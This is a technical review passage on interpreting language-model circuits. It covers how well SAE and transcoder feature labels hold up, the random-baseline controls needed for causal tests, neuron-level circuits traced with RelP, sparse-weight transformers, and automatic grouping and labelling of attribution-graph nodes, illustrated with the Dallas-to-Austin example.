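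To check that the new passages were a fair test, people compared some of those that failed to activate the feature with the original examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these failures as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the new passages that did activate the feature. So even a perfect description of what the examples have in common wouldn't always predict when a feature is active. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs. These figures probably understate the problem for the whole SAE, because only about a fifth of the sampled features met the conditions for the test, and Tian and colleagues think these may be the simpler ones.

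### Controls for causal tests

Tests of a node's effects avoid some of these problems. In FADE's test, researchers amplify or ablate a feature, and a judge checks whether the described concept becomes more or less common in the output. But random features can also have effects that look meaningful, so causal scores need controls too.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with ones that had parts fixed at or near random values. One of their tests edits facts, such as "Paris is in France", by replacing the values of selected features at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still treats its people as French speakers.

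In the main comparison, an SAE whose decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting directions scored 0.73 on this test, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary SAE. Its descriptions were almost as accurate, at 0.88 compared with 0.90. On this evidence, neither score can show that training has found the right directions.

The requirement that the vectors stay "close" to where they started was loose. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A vector that turns this far can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in this model's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These decoders could therefore still learn a great deal. When the researchers fixed the decoder completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and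 0.62. This is a fairer measure of what random directions can do, and it is still high enough that a causal score means little without such a baseline.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against using them. They did not test transcoders, which supply most of the nodes in attribution graphs.

### What a high score supports in a circuit

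Every feature in an attribution graph is active on the prompt, so a reader infers from the activation that the feature's description applies. The usual tests are most informative about this inference. Suppose a node labelled "Texas" scores 95% on detection with 100 activating passages and 100 random ones. The judge made ten mistakes in total, so it matched at least 90 of the activating passages to the label. The node is therefore probably responding to something about Texas. The label may still be too broad, or the prompt may be one of the exceptions, so it is worth checking which tokens activate the node.

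The score doesn't show that the node is active whenever Texas is relevant; checking that requires a sensitivity test. It also doesn't show that Texas is the node's only meaning, or that the model learned the node's pattern during training.

A high detection score doesn't show that the node makes words about Texas more likely, or that it supplied the intermediate step, Texas, when the model answered "Austin". An intervention score with random controls can support the first claim. The second needs an experiment on that circuit, such as replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and a group of nodes needs its own test. A low detection score isn't a good reason to leave a node out of a circuit, because the node may have a clear effect on the output that a description of its inputs can't capture.

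## Can circuits be built from neurons instead of learned features?

Researchers have built circuits from learned features for two main reasons. A feature usually responds to fewer things than a neuron, which makes it easier to label. In earlier comparisons, circuits of features also needed far fewer nodes than circuits of neurons to reproduce the same behaviour. Marks and colleagues also used features to edit a classifier. Ablating the features that people judged irrelevant to its task worked significantly better than ablating neurons, even though the neuron method had an unfair advantage.

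The argument about size now looks much weaker. Arora and colleagues found that most earlier comparisons had measured neurons at the wrong point in the MLP block. When they corrected this and used a better method for choosing nodes, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features.

### Neurons before the down-projection

They used a benchmark from Marks and colleagues, in which a model has to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject. It has four tasks, and each prompt has a counterpart that requires the other form:

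| Task | Prompt and verb | Counterpart and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

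Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they used 300 pairs of prompts to choose the nodes and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. They measured faithfulness and completeness with the logit difference between the two verb forms, and ablated nodes by setting them to their average activations. When the candidate nodes were MLP neurons, they didn't ablate the attention heads, so these scores don't show which heads matter.

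The last step of an MLP block, the down-projection, multiplies the hidden vector by *W*₂. Earlier circuit studies generally used the coordinates of the block's output as their neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues instead used the entries of the hidden vector, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller for similar scores.

They attribute the difference to the hidden layer's privileged basis. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own column of *W*₂ to the output, and in this model that column has 4,096 entries. A circuit therefore needs one node to keep the neuron's contribution before the down-projection, but can need thousands after it.

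This change didn't quite close the gap with SAE features. Arora and colleagues had chosen nodes with integrated gradients, which averages a gradient over several points between two activations. When they switched to a method called RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a larger SAE for the 2B model had little effect on circuit size.

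Paired prompts make the task easier than most real ones, because researchers often have no second prompt that differs in just one respect. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without the second prompt, measuring each activation relative to zero instead. Neurons before the down-projection still gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives.

A circuit with few nodes can still have too many connections, or edges, to read. To study these, the researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest edges between them. The circuit reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 edges.

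### How RelP scores a neuron

Activation patching measures a node's effect directly by giving the node its activation from the counterpart prompt, but it takes a separate run for each node. Relevance patching (RelP) estimates the results for all nodes at once. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) adapted it from an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Arora and colleagues developed the method concurrently and applied it to individual neurons.

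For the prompt "The parents" and its counterpart "The parent", it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation.
2. Hold some quantities fixed at their values for "The parents". These are the attention weights, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and a multiplier inside each neuron's nonlinear function.
3. Work backwards from the logit difference through this simplified model. A single backward pass gives each neuron a coefficient ρ, which estimates how much the logit difference changes for each unit of the neuron's activation.
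4. Multiply the coefficient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and average the result over all the training pairs.
5. Keep the neurons with the highest scores and test them as a circuit in the original, unsimplified model.

The score for neuron *i* on one pair of prompts, *x* and *x'*, is therefore

$$\text{score}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\rho_i$$

Ordinary attribution patching uses the same formula with the model's true gradient in place of ρ. The trouble is that a gradient describes only very small changes, and can be misleading about larger ones. Llama's MLP blocks show why. Each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

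$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u = s(g)\,g\,u$$

where *s* is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The SiLU curve has its lowest point near *g* = −1.28, where its value is about −0.28 and its slope is zero. A gradient at that point suggests that *g* has no influence on the neuron, although *g* is the reason the activation isn't zero. RelP instead fixes *s*(*g*) at 0.22, its value for this input. The function becomes 0.22*g*, which still gives −0.28 at this point but now has a slope of 0.22.

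With *s* fixed, the activation is proportional to the product of *g* and *u*, so multiplying each reading by its gradient counts the activation twice. If *g* = 2 and *u* = 3, then *s* is 0.88 and the activation is about 5.3, but *g* and *u* each get a score of 5.3. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product (the "half rule"), so each reading gets about 2.6. Without this rule, the score for a path through ten MLP blocks would be about 1,000 times too large.

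Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects measured by activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was also large for the residual stream. On another benchmark, where the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues found that RelP only tied with a simpler gradient method for the lowest average error.

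RelP can score both features and neurons. In the agreement experiments, it slightly improved circuits made from SAEs for MLP outputs but not those made from residual-stream SAEs. It improved neuron circuits more, so at least part of neurons' earlier disadvantage came from how researchers chose the nodes.

### The Dallas circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained for chat, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept each neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced, whatever the task. This left 257 neurons.

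The descriptions came from Choi and colleagues' database. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, which match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
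| State | 6 | The word "state" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts involving capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | For one neuron, words ending in "un" |

They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the new answers were consistent with the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. The researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, so the results show that a group can control the answer, but not that the groups are equally important.

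One "say a capital" neuron, described as 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', had a similar effect across a dataset of 50 such questions. Turning down this neuron alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent role in a task, and it required no SAE or transcoder.

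The matching groups are less conclusive than they look, because Arora and colleagues already knew which steps to look for and labelled only 9% of the neurons in the circuit. The other 234 also met the threshold for inclusion, but the diagram doesn't show what they contribute. Lindsey and colleagues also chose and grouped nodes by hand, so this weakness isn't specific to neurons.

### Sparse circuits with polysemantic nodes

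The "say Austin" neuron that responds to words ending in "un" shows that a circuit can be sparse without having monosemantic nodes. "Austin" doesn't end in "un", so a reader with only that description would be unlikely to guess why the neuron is in the circuit. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The group names are claims about the neurons' roles on one prompt, and would be wrong as general descriptions of what activates them.

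The agreement circuits contain similar mismatches between a neuron's description and its role. When a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject is neuron 12056 in layer 19. Its automatic description for positive activations mentions the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can", and the one for negative activations mentions direct references to objects or concepts. Neither description indicates that the neuron helps track whether an English subject is plural. Arora and colleagues worked this out by reading the examples, in which it activated negatively on plural subjects such as "they".

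Arithmetic gives the clearest cases. The researchers traced circuits for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for each digit. The best neuron for answers ending in 1 is described as responding to the word "and" before lists. In 99.9% of random pairings of a sum that ends in 1 with a sum that doesn't, this neuron contributes more to the one ending in 1. A neuron for answers ending in 7 is described as responding to years such as 2017 in texts about US presidents or historical timelines.

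With so many neurons to choose from, some might fit any pattern by chance. Arora and colleagues therefore also looked for neurons that depended on the remainder after dividing the answer by other numbers. They found only two, one for division by 2 and one for division by 5. Both numbers divide 10, so these exceptions make sense in decimal arithmetic.

Sparsity and monosemanticity are different properties. A circuit is sparse if few nodes matter on the prompts in the dataset, while a node is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept in all kinds of text. In the earlier example with three concepts at 120 degrees, the second coordinate was positive for concept B and negative for concept C. "B" is a complete label for that coordinate on prompts where C never appears, but it is wrong on prompts that contain C.

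The neuron for answers ending in 7 probably works in the same way. Addition problems don't mention presidents, so one meaning is enough to explain what the neuron does there. But someone who labelled it "answers ending in 7" would be misled if it appeared in a circuit for a history question, and someone who ablated it to change the model's arithmetic might also change how the model handles dates. A set of labels for one narrow task therefore can't explain what the neurons do across the whole model.

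How strongly a neuron is active also affects how easy it is to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a test in Gemma 3 4B of how easily examples of one unit's activations can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range. So the meaning of a strongly active neuron may be fairly clear, but interpreting a weakly active one requires more caution.

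### Neurons and transcoders on the same prompts

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) compare neurons and features more directly in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They built two graphs of Gemma 2 2B for each of 100 prompts similar to the Dallas prompt, one using transcoder features and the other using MLP neurons. Half the prompts were about US states and half about other countries. GPT-5 mini described the nodes in both graphs and grouped those with related meanings, leaving out any that didn't seem relevant to the prompt.

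| Average per graph | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the graph | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Nodes placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share of nodes placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

Patel and colleagues suggest that many of the neurons don't represent a clear concept. They took care to treat neurons and features alike, for instance by drawing examples from matching text and by describing each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. But the neuron graphs had more than three times as many nodes as the feature graphs, because the researchers kept 150 neurons per graph to make the number of grouped nodes similar. If less influential nodes are harder to group, this choice makes the neurons' percentage look worse.

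A node can also remain ungrouped because its description doesn't capture its role. This would probably happen to the neurons for last digits, since nobody would group "years in texts about US presidents" with arithmetic. The gap is therefore evidence that neurons are harder to interpret from automatic descriptions, and weaker evidence that they have no clear role in the computation.

Some of the groups missing from the neuron graphs were important. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group and the neuron graph didn't, so a reader of the neuron graph would miss the intermediate step. On the prompt about the state containing Wilmington, the neuron graph lacked the "Philadelphia" and "New Jersey" groups, which represent nearby places. These two examples don't show how often the intermediate step is missing.

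Neurons and transcoder features also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. It calls a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same directions as a neuron's own. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features accounted for roughly half of all feature activations in late layers. In the last third of layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder.

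The copies aren't exact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, so it responded in only some of the neuron's contexts. This may partly explain why features are easier to describe.

The remaining features are harder to justify as parts of the model. In the same layer, the researchers compared how a transcoder and the real MLP block respond to small changes in their input, where a score of 1 would mean that they respond in the same way. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. When the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random seed, most of the features that reappeared were neuron features.

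But transcoder features did capture things that single neurons missed. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers chose the best-matching neuron and the best-matching transcoder feature, then looked at the passage that activated each one most. The passage contained the phrase 76% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer, while the transcoder had features specifically for red, each combining two to four neurons. The researchers aren't sure how far the model itself represents such concepts as separate units.

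Transcoders also reconstruct the MLP output more accurately than a small set of the most active neurons. But when the researchers trained a simple linear correction for the neurons' output, using the neurons kept next-token predictions closer to the original model's than using the transcoders did. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

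### What learned features cost

A circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error, because all the neurons in an MLP block together reproduce its output exactly. A circuit of features needs error nodes, which have no labels, to account for what the SAE or transcoder misses. Researchers also have to train a new SAE or transcoder for each model, and for each checkpoint if they want to study how a model's circuits develop during training. The features depend partly on how researchers train the SAE or transcoder, as the earlier results on absorption and random seeds showed.

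The rule that selects active features adds another complication. Li found that zeroing a single feature usually changed which features the next TopK SAE selected. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

For example, suppose an SAE keeps only the two features with the highest pre-activations, and three features have pre-activations of 3.00, 1.20 and 1.19. If an intervention lowers the second pre-activation to 1.18, that feature's activation falls from 1.20 to zero, and the third feature's activation jumps from zero to 1.19. In a circuit diagram, one concept would replace another, although the input to the SAE had barely changed.

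Li's measurements suggest that much of this switching comes from the SAE. Decoding the features that had switched on or off produced a change typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the model's activations, and a simultaneous change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. In a test on verb agreement, the features that switched on accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on the output. A feature that switches on after an intervention may therefore have little to do with why the model's answer changed.

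A neuron's activation varies smoothly with its input, so neurons don't switch on and off in this way. But researchers still have to decide which neurons to include in a circuit. If they keep only the *k* most active ones at each token, a small change in the input can also change which ones they keep.

### Training a model with sparse weights

Neurons in ordinary models are hard to interpret partly because each has thousands of connections. To limit these connections, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading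 a concept over many coordinates.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes with which the model could still do it, fixing every other node at its average activation. They optimized the choice of nodes to reduce both task errors and circuit size. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

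The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP block produces two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it shows where the string begins. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
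3. The head copies the second signal forward, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects open brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the prompt gets longer. Two open brackets give 0.2 in a ten-token prompt but only 0.05 in a 40-token prompt, which is less than the 0.1 that one open bracket gives in ten tokens. If this explanation is right, the model should wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the test didn't rely on ablation.

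Even in sparse models, some nodes are polysemantic. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes in the quotation circuit kept the same meaning on all kinds of code. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models.

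They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond, with small networks called bridges translating between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A similar test for colons at the ends of lines worked less well. These results are preliminary and come from a four-layer model.

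A researcher replicated the work in 2026 using models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But a more basic problem was that the search could find circuits that didn't reflect how the model worked.

One test used a nonsense task that the model had never learned, which was to predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The search should have found no circuit for this task, but it found one of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", was smaller, with about 10 nodes.

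Other circuits performed a real task, but in a different way from the complete model. In the complete model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name, as expected. In the circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, but the circuit still performed the task because its remaining nodes were active only on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive on male names in the complete model but negative on female names in the circuit.

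The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for the search, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by outputting the pronoun that didn't match the second. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time, so it couldn't have been relying on the second method. But many of the circuits from repeated searches were wrong almost every time.

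These results are evidence against the search method, but not necessarily against training models with sparse weights. The replication also set ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful ones, though these would have needed about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

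The same concern applies less strongly to Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron circuits. They ranked neurons by their estimated effects in the full model instead of searching for the best-scoring set, so they had less opportunity to create a circuit that the model doesn't use. But their 40 test pairs came from the same templates as the training pairs, so a circuit that relied on a shortcut in those templates could still score well. Their steering experiments are less exposed to this problem because they changed a few neurons and left the rest of the model running.

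## How can the nodes of a whole circuit be grouped and labelled automatically?

Ameisen and colleagues note that an attribution graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. Labelling every node would not make the graph easy to read, because the reader would still have to work out which nodes belong to the same step. For the Dallas prompt, the long list of labels would include "landmarks in central Texas", "lists of US states and their capitals" and "the word 'state' in several languages".

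Most of these labels are input claims about text in general, but explaining a circuit requires role claims about one prompt. Many nodes can also contribute to the same step. Suppose ten features represent different aspects of Texas, and each adds 0.3 to the logit of "Austin". One feature alone makes "Austin" only about 1.35 times as probable relative to another token, so none looks important. Together they add 3, which makes "Austin" about 20 times as probable relative to that token.

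A supernode treats a group of nodes as one unit. Its label is a claim about what the nodes do together, and one of its edges can stand for hundreds of edges between individual nodes. Researchers can test the label by ablating or replacing the whole group. But a badly chosen group hides differences between its nodes. For example, if a supernode contains two neurons that respond to "Dallas", and one raises the logit of "Austin" while the other lowers it, the two effects cancel out in the diagram.

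At first, researchers formed supernodes by hand. Lindsey and colleagues, who drew the original Dallas graph, describe their diagrams as heavily simplified and partly subjective. According to Patel and colleagues, fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

### Grouping neurons by their inputs and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the whole process for the kind of neuron circuit that they had earlier traced in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ask the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the same question about many other cities, and trace a circuit for each. They then give each neuron an attribution profile on each prompt, which consists of two lists of numbers:

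$$\text{input}_k = x_k \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_k}, \qquad \text{output}_j = a\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *x_k* is the vector for token *k* of the prompt, and *ℓ_j* is the logit of a possible next token *j*. The gradients come from RelP's simplified version of the model. The input list estimates how much of the activation comes from each token, and the output list estimates how much the neuron adds to the logit of each of the five most likely answers. On the Dallas prompt, a neuron with an activation of 2 might get 1.5 from "Dallas" and 0.5 from "state". It might add 0.4 to the logit of "Austin" and subtract 0.1 from the logit of "Oklahoma".

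Labels are usually based on marked passages and lists of directly promoted tokens, which are more local evidence. Suppose a neuron is active on the colon after "Answer", where the model has to name the city. The marked token is the colon, even if the activation comes from "Dallas" several tokens earlier. A neuron at "Dallas" may also affect the answer only through later nodes, and a list of directly promoted tokens would miss this effect.

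To see how common this is, Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of the Llama model and found the 20 passages that activated each one most. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activation only in the first three layers. They also identified the neurons that contributed most to the correct next token in ordinary web text. In the first layer, more than half of the time, the top neuron was at an earlier token than the token where the model made its prediction.

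These measurements and the profiles both leave out the marker at the beginning of the text. In later layers, that marker receives more than half of the input attribution. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of attention, since heads often attend to the marker when there is nothing useful to copy. If so, leaving it out makes sense, but a late neuron's profile then covers less than half of its input attribution.

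### From profiles to clusters

Two neurons belong together if the same tokens drive them and they have the same effect on the answer. For neurons *i* and *j* on prompt *c*, let *A* be the cosine similarity of their input lists and *B* the cosine similarity of their output lists, with any negative value set to zero. Their overall similarity is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,A_{ij}^{(c)}\,B_{ij}^{(c)}}{A_{ij}^{(c)} + B_{ij}^{(c)}}$$

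where *C_ij* is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. If no circuit contains both, the similarity is zero.

The fraction is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. If the similarity is 0.9 for the input lists and 0.1 for the output lists, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but push the answer in opposite directions, *B* is zero and so is the result. This keeps apart the two "Dallas" neurons, whose effects would cancel out if they were grouped together.

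Spectral clustering, a standard method, then treats the similarities as connection strengths in a network and looks for tightly connected groups. The researchers choose the number of groups themselves, and used 64 for the capitals questions. They compared their formula with several alternatives, including k-means, a simpler clustering method, applied to the two lists joined end to end. With k-means, 10.3% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the answers, compared with a share that rounded to 0.0% with the harmonic mean, which also produced clusters much more even in size.

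The clusters are not sharply separated, however. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares how close neurons are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one. One variant scored 0.27, but it mixed opposite effects in 5.2% of pairs. All of these measures use only the profiles, so they can show that a clustering is tidy but not that it matches the steps of the computation.

### Describing a cluster

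To describe a cluster, ADAG averages the profiles of its neurons. An explainer then describes the averaged input profile and a simulator predicts it, as they do with activations for single neurons. Claude Haiku 4.5 does both jobs for the output profile, and the score is again a correlation. Another model condenses the best input and output descriptions into a label of a few words.

Arora and colleagues tested automatic labelling on eight groups of nodes that researchers had put together by hand for the Dallas circuit, so that bad clusters couldn't affect the result. An expert also wrote descriptions from the same information, and the same models scored the expert's descriptions and the automatic ones.

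| Group | Input: person | Input: model | Output: person | Output: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model did about as well as the expert on inputs and clearly better on outputs. But it wrote 20 candidates for each description and kept the one with the highest score, which is an advantage over anyone who writes only one. The scores are also only for describing good groups, so they don't measure how often the clustering produces such groups.

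### What ablating the clusters shows

The full pipeline, with no hand-made groups, found 25 clusters of neurons in the Dallas circuit. The model originally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. The researchers then set the neurons to zero, one cluster at a time, and recorded the model's answer each time.

Ablating the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Ablating "capital city first token" raised "Texas" to 93.4%. Both results fit the labels, since a model without the information about Dallas should be less certain which state to use, and one without the instruction to name a capital should give the state instead. Ablating any one of 22 other clusters left "Austin" at 94% or higher, so these changes aren't a general effect of removing a cluster.

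Some labels fit less well. ADAG marks clusters that suppress certain answers with "not", and ablating one of these, "not[southern capitals]", raised "Austin" to 98.4% as expected. But ablating "not[direct capital answers]" or "not[major city capitals]" lowered it slightly, to 95.3%. The short label for a cluster can also vary. Arora and colleagues list the same cluster as "small state names" in one table and "Delaware Wyoming" in another.

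More seriously, the label "Dallas Texas" joins two steps. In the hand-made graphs, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and that edge is the main evidence that the model works out the state first. No other cluster in ADAG's graph has a label that mentions Texas, so a reader can't see this step. ADAG probably joins the steps because the profiles relate each neuron to the words of the prompt and the possible answers, but not to the neurons in between. A neuron for the city and a neuron for the state both depend on "Dallas" and both favour "Austin", so their profiles may look much the same.

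The corresponding clusters for other prompts don't always have as large an effect as the "Dallas Texas" cluster either. When the answer was "Sacramento", ablating the "Los Angeles California" cluster still left that answer at 89.1%. Other neurons may also supply the state, or the clustering may have put some of the relevant neurons in other clusters. Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find clusters that influence whether the model gives harmful medical advice, a case with no human-made graph to reproduce.

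### Trying features on new prompts

We can also find out what a node does on one prompt by seeing how it responds to related prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026) do this for the features of a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They begin with the attribution graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which has 1,182 features.

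A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes about five short probes. For Dallas, they include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and a definition of a capital city. The researchers run every feature on every probe and note where it is most active, how often it peaks on the same word, and whether its activity is concentrated or spread out. Fixed rules then turn this record into one of four roles:

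| Role | Response to the probes | How the feature gets its name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one content word in at least 80% of probes | That word, such as "Texas" |
| Concept | Peaks on several content words | The word with the strongest activation |
| Relationship | Active across much of the prompt | A word plus "related", as in "(capital) related" |
| Say X | Peaks on words such as "is" or "the", from layer 7 on | A content word within seven tokens, as in "say Austin" |

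Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone who disagrees with an assignment can look up the rule that produced it, which isn't possible when a language model does the grouping.

One feature in layer 20 shows why the probes help. On the original prompt it is active only on "is", and weakly, so it could be a feature for the word "is". On the probes it is much more active on "is", "as" and "the", and most active on "the" just before "capital city". The pipeline therefore names it "say capital". This label is more informative than "is", but may not be quite right. In another probe the feature peaks just before "Austin", which suggests that it promotes the names of capitals as well as the word "capital". The rules could not produce the label "say a capital city" because they can only use words that occur in the probes.

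For the Dallas graph, the pipeline put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". Unlike ADAG, it separated the city from the state. About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through these features, compared with 30% for a published graph in which a person had grouped 21 features. The higher share is to be expected, because the pipeline grouped more than twenty times as many features.

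The rules are partly arbitrary, since Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds by hand on early examples. Moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so the exact values don't matter much. Having only four roles is harder to defend, because clustering algorithms that weren't given a fixed number of groups found between 8 and 13 types of feature. The four roles overlapped with these types but were coarser.

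### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo tested these groups with an experiment similar to the one in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones. For each of the 49 states other than Texas, they took a prompt about a city in that state, suppressed the state's features, amplified the Texas features, and checked whether the model named Austin. It did so for 40 states with the pipeline's Texas groups and for 38 with the human-labelled groups.

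As a control, they kept the human-chosen features but shuffled their labels, and this worked for none of the states. (They call this control "random" in the main text but describe the shuffling in the appendix.) Labels matter because they determine which features the experiment amplifies. Amplifying the 100 most influential features, whatever their labels, worked for only six states.

The pipeline's groups and the human groups performed almost equally well, but the pipeline's needed an average of about 96 amplified features per attempt, compared with four for the human groups. The human groups also tended to work at lower amplification. Perhaps many of the pipeline's features contribute little, and a group of 96 passes the test because it contains the few that matter. This can't be true in every case, because in one test about company founders, amplifying just the ten most influential features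 never changed the answer to the founder of Facebook, whereas amplifying all 67 features in the groups did.

The comparison also covers only half of the intervention. No human labels exist for the other 49 graphs, so the pipeline chose which features to suppress in every condition, including the human one.

The researchers then tried every pair of states and three other kinds of question, using the pipeline's labels on both sides. The other questions asked for the author of the book a character appears in, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of the artist who painted a picture. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the model switched to the new answer.

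| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups, best setting | Labelled groups, fixed setting | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8 | 31.4 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 90 | 77.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 132 | 41.7 | 23.5 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups, and the influential sets had about the same total influence as the labelled groups. The labelled groups did better than both in every case, but the evidence for paintings is weak. The comparison with influential sets covered only 56 of the 90 painting pairs. On those pairs, the labelled groups succeeded 16.1% of the time and the influential sets 7.1%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

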